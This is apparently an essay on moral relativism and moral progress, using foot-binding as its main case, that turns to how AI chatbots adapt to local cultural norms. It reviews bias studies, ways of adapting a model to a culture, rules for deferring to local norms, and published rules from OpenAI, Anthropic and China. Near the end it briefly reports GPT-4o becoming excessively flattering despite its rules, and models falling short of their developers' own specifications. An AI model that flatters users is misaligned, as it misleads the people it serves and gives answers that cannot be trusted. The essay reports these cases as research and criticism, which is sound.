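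Pérez Navarro concludes that this kind of relativism is the only view that makes talk of moral progress rational. That seems too strong. Chemists think their predecessors' phlogiston theory was false and admit that some of their own theories may be wrong, yet they are not relativists about chemistry. Someone who believes in objective moral truth can apparently be confident and open to being wrong in the same way. Pérez Navarro's defence also does not remove Sodoma's difficulty, since people in the society with compulsory foot-binding could use it too. He may have shown that relativists can call a change progress without contradicting themselves, but they still have no reason to trust that judgment more than the opposite judgment of people with other standards.

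### Better cooperation and less inner conflict

Wong can reject step 4 because he thinks all moralities share the functions of cooperation and motivational coherence. Sodoma infers from this, in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, that a change is progress if it helps a morality fulfil its functions better, and decline if it makes this harder. Wong himself says little about progress, though he has remarked that moralities could be expected to perform their functions more or less well. A later code is not automatically better, because it may produce more conflict than the one it replaced.

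The end of foot-binding is less obviously progress by this measure. The custom lasted for centuries in a society whose members cooperated on a huge scale, and it helped families arrange marriages. If cooperation were morality's only function, foot-binding might have served it well enough. Ending it was more clearly progress by Wong's other requirements, because a woman who could hardly walk had less power to act on her own aims, and many mothers had to hurt children they loved. Ending the custom removed that conflict and gave the next generation of women more effective agency.

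Velleman's relativism also provides a measure of progress. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, the purpose of a shared way of life is to let people understand one another, so Sodoma counts any change that helps them do this as progress. This measure may still apply to foot-binding, even though everyone in a Chinese village understood why a girl's feet were bound, because people can understand a custom without understanding what it is like for those who suffer from it. Elsewhere Sodoma develops Velleman's view by treating the introduction of missing moral concepts as a central case of progress. The concept of sexual harassment, for example, let women explain a wrong they had found hard to describe. If girls in pain had no accepted way to say that their mothers were wronging them, the campaign against foot-binding may have helped others understand these girls.

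These measures belong to the universal part of each theory, but relativists who use them can still deny that all societies progress towards the same morality. Sodoma thinks this is an advantage, because Europeans often justified colonial rule by assuming that other peoples would progress by becoming more like them. The same assumption is a danger in the case of foot-binding, since missionaries led some of the campaigns against it and Chinese reformers worried about foreign opinion. If progress means that a morality works better, China could progress by giving up foot-binding without otherwise moving towards European morality.

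Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, reject any account that measures progress only by how well a morality performs its function. They think there are several irreducible kinds of moral progress, and that people who know how fallible they are should be wary of deciding in advance what it consists of. Foot-binding gives some support to their view. Even if the custom had made Chinese society more harmonious, most of us would still think ending it was an improvement, because of what it did to the girls.

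### Solving problems

The pragmatist philosopher Philip Kitcher begins closer to the girls' suffering. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that human beings invented ethics some 50,000 years ago to remedy what he calls altruism failures, in which people fail to respond to others' needs and wishes. Ethics later acquired further functions. He counts a change as progressive if it helps a moral code serve these functions better, and regressive if it does the opposite. According to Sodoma, Kitcher defines moral truth in terms of progress, reversing the more usual idea that progress means getting closer to the truth.

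In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher describes progress as solving problems. Medicine improves when doctors learn to treat diseases, though nobody has a complete picture of perfect health. Likewise, a society can make moral progress by overcoming particular problems without knowing what an ideal society would be like. Foot-binding was a clear example of such a problem. Parents were failing to respond to their daughters' pain, partly because the marriage convention left them no good alternative until the associations provided one.

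The solution also did harm. In *Cinderella's Sisters* (2005), the historian Dorothy Ko describes the campaign that began in Shanxi province in 1917, in which officials inspected women's feet and imposed fines. Unbinding could be painful and could not restore a natural foot, and older women came to feel ashamed of feet that people had once admired. Kitcher's account allows for such cases. In a passage that Sodoma quotes, he says that when a change brings both gains and losses, the gains may be large enough to make it progressive overall. Otherwise it may be possible to separate its progressive parts from its regressive ones, or the mixture may allow no verdict. In Shanxi, we can say that sparing the girls was progress without saying the same of humiliating the older women.

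Kitcher's account does not make later codes automatically better, since a society can create new problems or neglect old ones. The harder question is what counts as a problem. A father in 1800 might have said that the problem was how to find his daughter a good husband, and that foot-binding solved it. In the later book, Kitcher answers by imagining a conversation among everyone affected, in which they know the facts and look for an outcome they can all live with. Six-year-old girls had no say in whether their mothers bound their feet, so the father's description of the problem leaves out the people who suffered most. But someone who believes in a strict hierarchy will not see why daughters should have an equal voice, and Kitcher can answer only by defending the conversation as the right method for every society. This is a reasonable position, and Kitcher does not call himself a relativist,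 but a relativist who adopts it has again accepted a universal standard.

### Discovery or drift?

Moral realists agree that relativism rules out moral progress, and they treat this as a reason to reject relativism. On their view, foot-binding was always wrong, and people in China eventually discovered this, much as astronomers discovered that the earth goes round the sun. Progress brings people's beliefs and conduct closer to the moral truth. Later moral codes need not be better than earlier ones, because a society can forget or reject something its ancestors knew.

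Realists also argue that discovery best explains how morals have changed. In Michael Huemer's version of the argument, as Sauer and colleagues describe it, slavery, torture, war and colonial rule have all declined, mostly in recent centuries, and attitudes on many different issues have moved in the same liberal direction. Huemer thinks other theories cannot explain why these changes are so recent and fit together so well. In his view, people with greater cognitive ability tend to be less biased and more influential, so they give up morally unjustified prejudices sooner and the rest of society gradually follows them.

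Critics such as Nathan Cofnas and Jeroen Hopster argue that liberal moralities spread because people find safety and equal dignity attractive, and because liberal societies tend to be richer and better at cooperating. On this account, attitudes could have moved in a consistent direction without anyone discovering moral truths. Moral change would then be a kind of drift, since its direction would depend on what appeals to people and not on what is true.

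To tell discovery from drift, we can ask whether people would have changed their minds even if nothing had been wrong with the practice. This test makes Appiah's history awkward for realists. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) lists changing honour codes among the proposed causes of moral revolutions, along with art, economic conditions and problems in existing codes. A change in what people find honourable can end harmless customs as easily as cruel ones. The year Kang Youwei complained about foot-binding, he also urged the emperor to let Chinese men cut off their braids, another custom that foreigners mocked. If ridicule was enough to discredit a hairstyle, the success of the campaign against foot-binding is weak evidence that its supporters had discovered a moral truth.

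The economy may have mattered even more. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue from interviews with elderly women in rural China that foot-binding helped keep young girls sitting at home, where they spun and wove. When cheap factory-made cloth made this work less valuable, families had less reason to bind their daughters' feet. If Bossen and Gates are right, many villagers may have given up foot-binding before they decided it was wrong. Sauer and colleagues note that people often adopt progressive values only once a change is under way.

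Realists can reply that honour and economic interest had kept people from seeing an obvious wrong. On this view, once small feet no longer brought a good marriage or useful work, families could look at a crying child and judge the custom fairly. This reply is plausible and fits Huemer's claim that progress comes from overcoming bias. But the history of foot-binding is not enough to decide between realism and Kitcher's view, because Kitcher can say that the same changes helped parents respond to their daughters' pain, without adding that the parents discovered a fact independent of human needs.

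Realists would have a stronger case if they could show that people usually reach better moral views by reasoning. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examine evidence that moral reasoning is a powerful cause of changes in moral belief and evidence that it explains particular historical cases of progress. They argue that both lines of evidence depend on assumptions they don't support, and that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Reasoning may still contribute. Good arguments against foot-binding were available for a long time and did little by themselves, but without them the reformers might not have known what to campaign for.

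A realist can hold that moral progress sometimes happens without anyone discovering a moral truth. If foot-binding was objectively wrong, its end was an improvement even if cheap cloth caused it. Buchanan and Powell would not count such a change as moral progress in their narrower sense, which requires that people bring it about at least partly by using or improving their moral capacities. Other philosophers count any morally desirable change as moral progress.

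But realists still have to explain how we can know which changes are improvements. They condemn foot-binding by relying on their present moral judgments, just as appraiser relativists do. Belief in progress even gives realists a reason to doubt those judgments, because if intelligent and conscientious people were badly wrong about foot-binding for centuries, we may be just as wrong about something that seems acceptable today. Realists can admit this and keep looking for their mistakes, and they can say what a mistake would be even if nobody ever noticed it. A relativist who judges progress only by present standards can expect those standards to change, but has no further standard by which the change would correct an error.

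## Whose norms does an AI system adopt when it adapts to a culture?

Companies that want a chatbot to fit a country's norms must find out what those norms are. They can use surveys, local writing or what local people tell them, and their choice of source may change whose views count as the culture's. Even a chatbot that nobody has adapted isn't neutral, because far more of its training text comes from some societies than from others.

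### The Western default

In 2024 Tao and colleagues asked five of OpenAI's language models ten questions from international values surveys. The models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Researchers have since found a similar tendency in models from other companies. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models, two of them Chinese, and found that most gave answers closest to those from the United States when the question named no culture.

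Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario put an ordinary act, such as talking, kissing or reading a newspaper, in a particular situation. When the researchers asked four models to rate the scenarios without naming a society, three gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings second closest to its estimates for the United States. These ratings were not especially close to Americans' answers in the survey, so the models seem to default to their own idea of American norms more than to the norms Americans reported.

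The same tendency appears in personal advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, with users from ten countries. Two other language models scored each answer from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and these scores were compared with those of the user's country in the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about family, religion and politics. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores, and for Nigeria the gap was 1.85 points. Japan was the exception, because the models treated Japanese users as more collectivist than Japanese people say they are.

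These figures are rough because the two scoring models agreed only moderately and some survey questions matched the dilemmas poorly. For example, Jeripity Venkata compared advice about arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce, though plenty of people disapprove of both. The study also did not track what happened to anyone who took the advice. Still, a default like this could hurt users. A young Nigerian who asks whether to take a job against her parents' wishes may hear that the choice is hers alone, when defying them could mean losing the people she depends on.

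Users outside the West may also get fewer warnings about local customs and laws. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests covering ten countries, includes 100 requests per country in which the user is about to break a local taboo, rule of etiquette or law without realising it. In a Turkish example, the user mentions throwing away bread, which people there consider disrespectful, as a small detail of a larger task. Ten leading models recognised such problems 83.2% of the time on average when asked about them directly, but 49.9% of the time when they were details in a longer request. This second average was 69.5% for the United States, 37.7% for India and 38.5% for Türkiye. The tests used one language per country, so they could not show whether the models knew less about India or handled Hindi less well. Most of the 27 models built for particular countries scored below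 15%.

Knowing local norms is useful to dissenters as well as conformists. Someone who wants to criticise a blasphemy law needs to know what it punishes. *XL-SafetyBench* gives a model credit for recognising a local sensitivity, but no extra credit for adding that many local people think the rule is outdated. Two native speakers per country, all with university degrees, chose the final items, and either could reject an item as invalid. The test therefore measures whether models recognise norms that two educated people both recognise, and provides little evidence about who disputes them.

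### Four ways to adapt a model

The simplest way for an AI system to choose which culture's norms to adopt is to go by the language of the conversation. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages. Translating a question changed the answers, but in three of the four models it moved them slightly further from those of people who had taken the survey in that language. Language also cannot identify a country when several countries share it. Eriksson and his co-authors had answers to the same Arabic questionnaire from Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the four models they tested reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

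Language can also change a model's behaviour in ways that its developers did not intend. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a study of 309,815 real conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in 20 languages. Researchers used a Claude model to label the values in each answer, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude's answers leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may therefore form different opinions of how good it is.

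Anthropic does not know what causes these differences or how much of the variation is desirable. Claude may be following the manners of each language's speakers, or its training may have worked less well in languages with little data. The study did not measure whether Hindi speakers wanted more warmth and less criticism. The Decoder also notes that the study's four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments, and that the model assigning the labels came from the same family as the models studied.

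The second method is to name a country. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three ways to do this: saying that the user is from Egypt, telling the model to answer as an Egyptian, and asking it to predict how an Egyptian would answer. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. With GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, it closed about a fifth of the gap between the model's usual answers and those of people in the country. Saying where the user was from, which is closest to the information a chatbot might have about a real user, closed only about 2% of the gap. So models may be able to predict a country's opinions better than they reflect them when answering someone from there. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy. A model adapted this way might reflect the views a country is best known for but miss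 many of its other views.

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on selected examples, such as survey answers. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training on the World Values Survey alone worked poorly and that adding descriptions of how people should behave in particular situations helped. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) instead had models play roles in social situations adapted to a culture, and used the resulting conversations for training. This brought the models' answers closer to survey data, but language models wrote the conversations and may have introduced their own stereotypes.

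The fourth method is to learn values from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers which goals would best explain people's choices. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied this to people playing a cooking game in which they could help another player. According to the University of Washington (2025), agents that learned from Latino players were more altruistic, and this carried over to a different situation where the agents could give money to someone in need. One of the researchers suggested that a company could use the approach to teach a model a culture's values before releasing it there.

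An earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), compares such a system to a child who learns the values of the community it grows up in. But some children grow up to disagree with their communities, as Hanne did in the Harbour, the invented fishing society where creditors take a dead debtor's children. A system that learns one set of goals for a whole group will tend to miss people like her. It may also mistake fear for approval. If it observed families in the Harbour handing over their children, it could infer that they valued the practice, when some were only afraid of the creditors.

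### An average that hides a minority

Suppose Hanne has campaigned for some years, and a survey asks 1,000 adults in the Harbour to rate the practice from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). In these invented results, 600 people answer 9 and 400 answer 2. The average is

(600 × 9 + 400 × 2) / 1,000 = 6.2,

which looks like mild approval, though nobody in the Harbour mildly approves. A town where 800 people answer 6 and 200 answer 7 would have exactly the same average and almost no disagreement.

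Suppose researchers ask a model to predict each person's answer and tell it only that the person lives in the Harbour. The table compares three ways the model could respond. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the real answers.

| The model's answers | Average | Correct predictions | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 9, the commonest answer | 9 | 60% | 0% |
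| Always 6, the average rounded | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 9 for a random 60% of people and 2 for the rest | 6.2 | 52% | 100% |

The random answers reproduce the Harbour's disagreement, but they are right for only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), compared with 60% for always giving the majority's view. Researchers who choose the model with the most correct predictions will therefore choose the one that never gives the view of the 400 people in the minority. A model that could predict from other information who objects to the practice would do well on both measures, but it is hard to make such predictions.

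*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) shows how hard it is for models to predict an individual's values. Ziaei gave models a description of about 60 words of each person, covering age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, and asked them to predict the person's answers to six questions from the World Values Survey. The test covered 10,000 answers from 12 countries. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had fine-tuned on answers to other questions in the survey, was right 57.9% of the time. Always giving the most common answer in the person's country would have been right 63.2% of the time.

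The fine-tuned model's answers also varied only half as much as people's. The model kept 70–87% of the human variation in the Western countries but 11% in Nigeria, so it made Nigerians look far more united than they are. Much of the loss came before Ziaei's own training. The original model, trained only to predict text, gave answers that varied slightly more than people's, and the first stage of teaching it to follow instructions removed about half of that variation. Making the fine-tuned model's answers more random did not restore the lost variation. Fine-tuning did bring the predicted answers closer to the real ones overall, because it corrected mistakes about where most people stood. A company that trained its chatbot this way could therefore improve how it represents the majority in each country while making dissenters harder to see.

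*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a country has one set of values for a model to learn. It sorts people around the world into five types, from the curious to the authority-minded, and finds that countries differ mainly in their mix of these types. An authority-minded Swede might have more in common with an authority-minded Nigerian than with many other Swedes. The language models it studies cluster in a small area at the edge of the human range.

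The majority-average problem also affects how researchers score advice. One of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas is whether a woman should continue her career after marriage. The benchmark is a survey question about gender roles, on which India scores 2.08. If a model's advice to an Indian user scores 3.9, it counts as 1.82 points too individualist. But the woman asking may be one of the many Indians who disagree with the national average, and may be asking for that reason, so advice that suited her would count as an error.

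A chatbot that matched the full range of opinion by giving each user a view drawn at random from the population would be useless to her. A more helpful chatbot would tell her that people in her country are divided, roughly how they divide, and what each side says. A model cannot get credit for that answer in a test like Ziaei's, which requires a single number.

### How stable are the results?

Small changes in a test can also alter which culture a model seems to resemble. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the order of a survey's answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. Even when told to answer as people from particular countries, the models gave answers that differed more from real people's answers than people in different countries differed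 from each other.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, values the lives of people from some countries more than others. The model showed preferences when they made it choose between two countries, but when they let it say it had no preference, it did so every time. They warn that researchers could reach almost any conclusion about a model's culture by choosing the right test. A company could also choose a test that makes its chatbot look well adapted to a culture, then advertise the result.

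Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models by repeating questions, rewording the instructions and changing their tone from neutral to friendly or combative. In 49 of 117 combinations of a model and a question, the resulting variation was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone moved one model 2.4 units on a map of national values, about the distance between some countries. Even so, under neutral instructions, every model they could place on the map fell in the self-expression half, where Western countries tend to be. The evidence for a broad Western lean is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any model is closer to, say, Sweden than to Canada.

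### Tests of disagreement within countries

Most cultural tests compare whole countries. *MyCulture* (2025), a test about Malaysia's many ethnic groups, describes earlier tests as often international but "monocultural at the national level". A few researchers have started to measure differences within countries.

Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked people from five regions of India about everyday customs. Respondents in the north said people usually give new parents jewellery, those in the south said bangles, and those in the east and west said clothes. Every region had a clear answer to 132 of the questions, but all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of these. Eight leading models gave fully correct answers about a named region at most 20.9% of the time. When the question did not name a region, they chose answers from central and northern India more often than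 chance would predict. A chatbot that adapts to "Indian" norms may therefore be adopting those of northern or central India.

But the study had only five respondents per region and recorded an answer for a region only if at least four of them agreed. The majority problem therefore arises within regions instead of within countries. The questions also concern customs such as gifts and festivals, on which dissent is seldom a moral matter.

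In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used cultural consensus theory to measure agreement among people in ten countries and among ten models, each prompted in six ways to answer for each country. The method, which comes from anthropology, looks for a shared pattern in answers and calculates how much of the variation it explains. On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the same consensus answers as the people but agreed with one another more than the people did. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another, but their shared answers mostly differed from the people's. On happiness, the models agreed less than the people did. These results are better evidence of how alike the models are than of how much disagreement any one model would predict within a country. Researchers could test those predictions by asking each model what share of the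 population rejects a norm and checking its estimate against a survey.

Even a model that passed such a test might fail to represent Hanne's view at the start of her campaign. When one person in 1,000 objects to a practice, a model can leave her out and still estimate public opinion almost perfectly. To test whether a model could recognise a reformer that early, researchers would have to ask it for the best case against a norm that nearly everyone accepts, and judge its answer by something other than how many local people agree.

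## Should an AI system defer to local norms, and where should it stop?

Even a developer who knew exactly what people in a country thought would have to decide how far a chatbot should defer to them. Cultural deference is a policy about what an AI system says and does, while relativism is a theory about what makes moral judgments true, and people can accept either without the other. An objectivist may think a custom is plainly wrong and still not want a foreign company's chatbot to tell people so. A relativist whose own moral code includes a strong commitment to frankness may want the chatbot to condemn the custom everywhere.

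### Reasons to defer that do not need relativism

Companies that build chatbots have no mandate to settle other countries' moral disputes. OpenAI makes a similar argument in explaining its approach to the Model Spec, the published rules for its models. It says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

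Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) make a more general argument in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that societies hold together despite lasting disagreement because people have ways of preventing and resolving conflict, including a common sense of what is appropriate in each setting. They reject the idea that these disagreements are only misunderstandings between people who share some deep goal. Aligning AI systems with a single set of values may therefore impose one group's values on others. They would rather have systems that behave appropriately wherever people use them, so that an assistant for comedy writers follows different standards from one in a kindergarten.

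Leibo and his co-authors grant that a sense of what is appropriate can also stabilise bad behaviour. They call a behaviour a norm when a widespread, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. In the Harbour, where creditors take a dead debtor's children, people presumably disapprove of anyone who hides a runaway, so hiding one is inappropriate there, but it doesn't follow that hiding one is wrong. Leibo and his co-authors add that nobody acting alone can change what is appropriate among strangers, though people acting together can. That leaves room for reformers, but a developer deciding whether a chatbot should help a reformer needs some reason besides appropriateness.

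The argument from legitimacy also affects whom a system should defer to. A parliament or a court may have a claim to settle a dispute for a country. A majority in a survey has a weaker claim, and a government that jails its critics has a weaker one still.

Uncertainty is another reason to defer. Developers may be wrong about morality, and they often know little about local life, including what will happen to a user who follows their chatbot's advice. But local majorities may be wrong too. Not knowing the consequences is mainly a reason to ask questions and give fuller information, which a chatbot can do without adopting the majority's view. And there is very little uncertainty about some moral questions, such as whether slavery is wrong.

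Developers also have to consider how many people they reach. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to figures cited in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), so a company whose chatbot gives odd opinions can mislead people on every continent. This is a good reason for companies not to spread their own moral views. It is also a reason not to give every user in a country the majority's view, because that would push all the country's dissenters toward it.

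### Whose code?

Someone who defers to local norms because they believe in relativism still has to choose which code to follow. If a girl in the Harbour asks whether she may refuse a marriage, an agent relativist will say that the Harbour's code determines whether her refusal would be right. But answering her is also an act, and the company is responsible for it. If the company is American, an agent relativist should judge its answer by American standards rather than the Harbour's, and those standards may require the company to tell a frightened teenager where she can get help.

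A chatbot has no society of its own, so when it says "that would be wrong", an appraiser relativist has to decide whose judgment that is. If it is the developer's, the developer's standards apply. If the chatbot is a tool that helps users work out what they think, the user's standards apply, and these may differ from her neighbours'.

Neither kind of relativism gives a government's standards a special place. A government may have the power to block a chatbot, and perhaps the right to regulate it, but those are political and legal claims. For example, the government of the United Arab Emirates wanted its own version of ChatGPT, but roughly nine in ten residents are foreign nationals, many of them from South Asia. The government, Emirati citizens and the majority of residents may therefore have three different sets of norms, and a relativist needs a theory of political authority to choose between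 them.

### Four rules and three requests

Suppose the Harbour now has a chatbot. Most people there still accept the creditors' practice, and most also think that a daughter should marry the man her parents choose. A visitor asks the chatbot what to bring to a funeral supper. A girl of sixteen asks whether it would be wrong to refuse the husband her parents have arranged for her. Hanne asks for a leaflet against the creditors and a plan to recruit her neighbours. Their answers depend on which rule the developer has chosen:

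| Rule | The visitor | The girl | Hanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the local majority | Bring bread, never money | Refusing would be wrong | No help |
| Follow the majority above a floor | The same | Refusing would be wrong, unless the floor protects consent to marriage | Help only if the floor covers her cause or protects dissent |
| Describe norms and dissent without a verdict | Bring bread, though some younger families welcome money | Most older people think so and many younger ones do not | A leaflet for her, and one for the creditors if they ask |
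| State a view and accommodate disagreement | The same | Refusing is not wrong, and here is how to raise it with your parents | A leaflet, with agreement, and help for the creditors in answering it |

The rules hardly differ on the funeral supper because custom decides what is polite. If everyone in the Harbour takes a gift of money as an insult, bringing money is rude, and there is no deeper truth about manners for the chatbot to get wrong. Simple cultural relativism is roughly correct about etiquette. But some rules of etiquette also matter morally. Suppose women in the Harbour eat only after the men have finished, and a couple ask when to sit down. They want advice about manners, but a chatbot that gives the majority's answer will tell the wife to wait. If it adds that some families have dropped the custom, the couple can choose.

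The girl's question is partly about facts, and a chatbot should address those first, whichever rule it follows. In many arranged marriages the parents propose a match and their son or daughter can decline it, so she may be able to refuse without breaking any norm. If she cannot decline, the marriage is forced, and she needs to know her legal position, whether anyone is likely to hurt her and who could help.

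A chatbot that follows the majority answers the moral part of her question by telling her that she would be doing wrong. By repeating the majority's verdict, it takes her parents' side in a family dispute. Tolerance of her parents' way of life doesn't require this, because tolerance only rules out interference, and answering a girl's question about her own life is hardly interference.

Describing who thinks what avoids this, and it may be the most useful answer if she wants to think the matter over. But it is a poor answer if she is asking whether she is a bad daughter. Under the fourth rule, the chatbot would tell her plainly that she is not, explain why her parents may see it differently and suggest how to talk to them, which is close to what Wong means by accommodation. However, one company would then be giving the same verdict to every girl who asks, including some who would be in danger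 if they acted on it. The chatbot can reduce this risk by treating "Is it wrong to refuse?" and "Is it safe to refuse tonight?" as separate questions.

Hanne's request makes the reformer's dilemma a practical problem. Under simple cultural relativism, she is wrong until she persuades a majority, and the majority rule makes that harder because the chatbot refuses to help anyone whose view is unpopular. In the earlier invented survey, 600 of 1,000 adults approved of the practice. If 101 of them changed their minds, the chatbot would start helping Hanne and refuse to help the creditors.

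A defender of the majority rule can reply that people may approve of both a practice and open debate about it. If the chatbot defers to their norm about debate, it can write the leaflet. This is a good reply for societies that value free argument, but it fails where most people think troublemakers should keep quiet, and reformers there probably need the help more.

Adding a floor protects Hanne only if it covers her cause. Making children work without pay is forced labour, which many floors would rule out. Suppose she campaigned instead for widows to be allowed to own boats. The floor may not cover that cause, and then the chatbot would again side with the majority. A floor that only lists terrible wrongs therefore helps reformers whose views its writers already share. To help other reformers, it has to protect dissent whatever the cause.

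Under the third rule, Hanne can get her leaflet even if no one at the company agrees with her, which helps a lot when a reformer is still alone. The creditors can get a leaflet too, and because they have more money for printing, they may gain more from the chatbot's help than she does.

But this third rule shares the majority rule's weakness when a society accepts an atrocity. If most people in a country wanted to exterminate a minority, the majority rule would have the chatbot endorse the killing, and the third rule would have it report that opinion was divided and help both sides make their case. Both rules need a minimum standard that the chatbot keeps to whatever local opinion is, as almost any relativist or objectivist would agree.

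The fourth rule lets a system condemn the atrocity, provided its view is right. A chatbot built long before Hanne's campaign from the writings of earlier generations of the Harbour would probably have told her that she was mistaken. In that case, its willingness to help people it disagreed with would have been more useful to her than its opinion.

### What developers and governments let local norms change

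OpenAI's rules combine the third rule with a floor. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should normally set out the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, it should clearly state that these are wrong. Another OpenAI example is a question about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value it and mentions human-rights criticism of some rulings, without adding that modern courts should probably replace it.

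The girl's question falls between these examples. Forced marriage violates the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but a model might treat her question as one about family life, on which it should stay neutral. OpenAI also wanted models to give each view attention partly in proportion to how widely people accept it. If a model measured acceptance in the Harbour, her view would get the least space.

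OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. It wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the new version models should follow relevant social norms by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. This seems to rule out the majority rule for moral questions. If a model guessed from the girl's location that she wanted the Harbour's verdict and gave it to her as the answer, it would be making the kind of inference OpenAI forbids.

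Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection. Hanne could therefore presumably ask the model to set aside the Harbour's norms and argue her case.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and finds the company's red lines unchanged. These limits apply wherever OpenAI's models are used, and they cover forced labour, persecution, mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic processes. But OpenAI now puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law when it explains what its unbreakable rules are for, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake. The change could matter to Hanne, because if the Harbour made it a crime to campaign against creditors, a rule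 against helping people break the law would make that local norm part of the limits meant to apply everywhere. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

OpenAI has separate commitments for country-specific versions of ChatGPT, such as the one it has piloted for students in Estonia. Where the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises that each answer will indicate what type of information is missing and why. A user in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content would at least learn that information had been left out because of the law, and could look for it elsewhere.

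This protection has two gaps. The first is that in 2025 OpenAI encouraged, but did not require, businesses and governments building their own products on its models to follow its rules on localisation and transparency. In one of the company's examples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the person using the product may not know about the instruction. A ministry could apparently build a chatbot that took the government's side on a moral question, as long as it respected the red lines and OpenAI's usage policies.

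The second gap is that the principle that helps dissenters most directly, that no topic is off limits, was among the easiest to change. Localisation could override only principles at the lowest level, which OpenAI calls "guideline", and this was one of them in the 2025 version. OpenAI's reason for the principle was that refusing to discuss a polarising subject implicitly endorses the status quo, and its example was a question about the killing of protesters at Tiananmen Square. Dissenters kept some protection, because another rule told models not to steer users by refusing to engage with controversial topics.

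Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude comes closer to the fourth rule. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people across deep moral divisions and is reticent about personal opinions. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its views. This reticence applies mainly to questions, such as abortion, on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. On other questions, Claude should be willing to speak plainly. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of making the world less diverse. Businesses that deploy Claude can adjust many of its defaults but cannot turn it against its users, and Claude is absolutely prohibited from a short list of actions, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

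Whether Claude should tell the girl that she may refuse therefore depends on who counts as reasonable and informed. If the Harbour's elders do, her question is contested and Claude should be reticent. If nobody who would force a girl to marry counts as reasonable, Claude can answer her directly, but then Anthropic has used a moral standard to decide which disagreements deserve neutrality.

China's government also sets limits through its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which have applied to services for the public in mainland China since August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and respect social morality. They must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, and they must take steps to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, sex and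 other characteristics. Some of these duties would fit into a Western company's rules. The political ones are the state's norms, and a provider has to follow them whatever its users think. A Chinese Hanne might get help campaigning against an ordinary local abuse, but probably not if she blamed the political system for it.

A 2024 technical standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee makes the limits more precise. Providers had to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and customs. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A provider therefore could not block every sensitive subject, and its model had to be able to discuss much of Chinese politics acceptably.

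Models also don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited this. A model that flatters its users will agree with both the girl and her parents when each of them consults it.

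### Who sets the floor?

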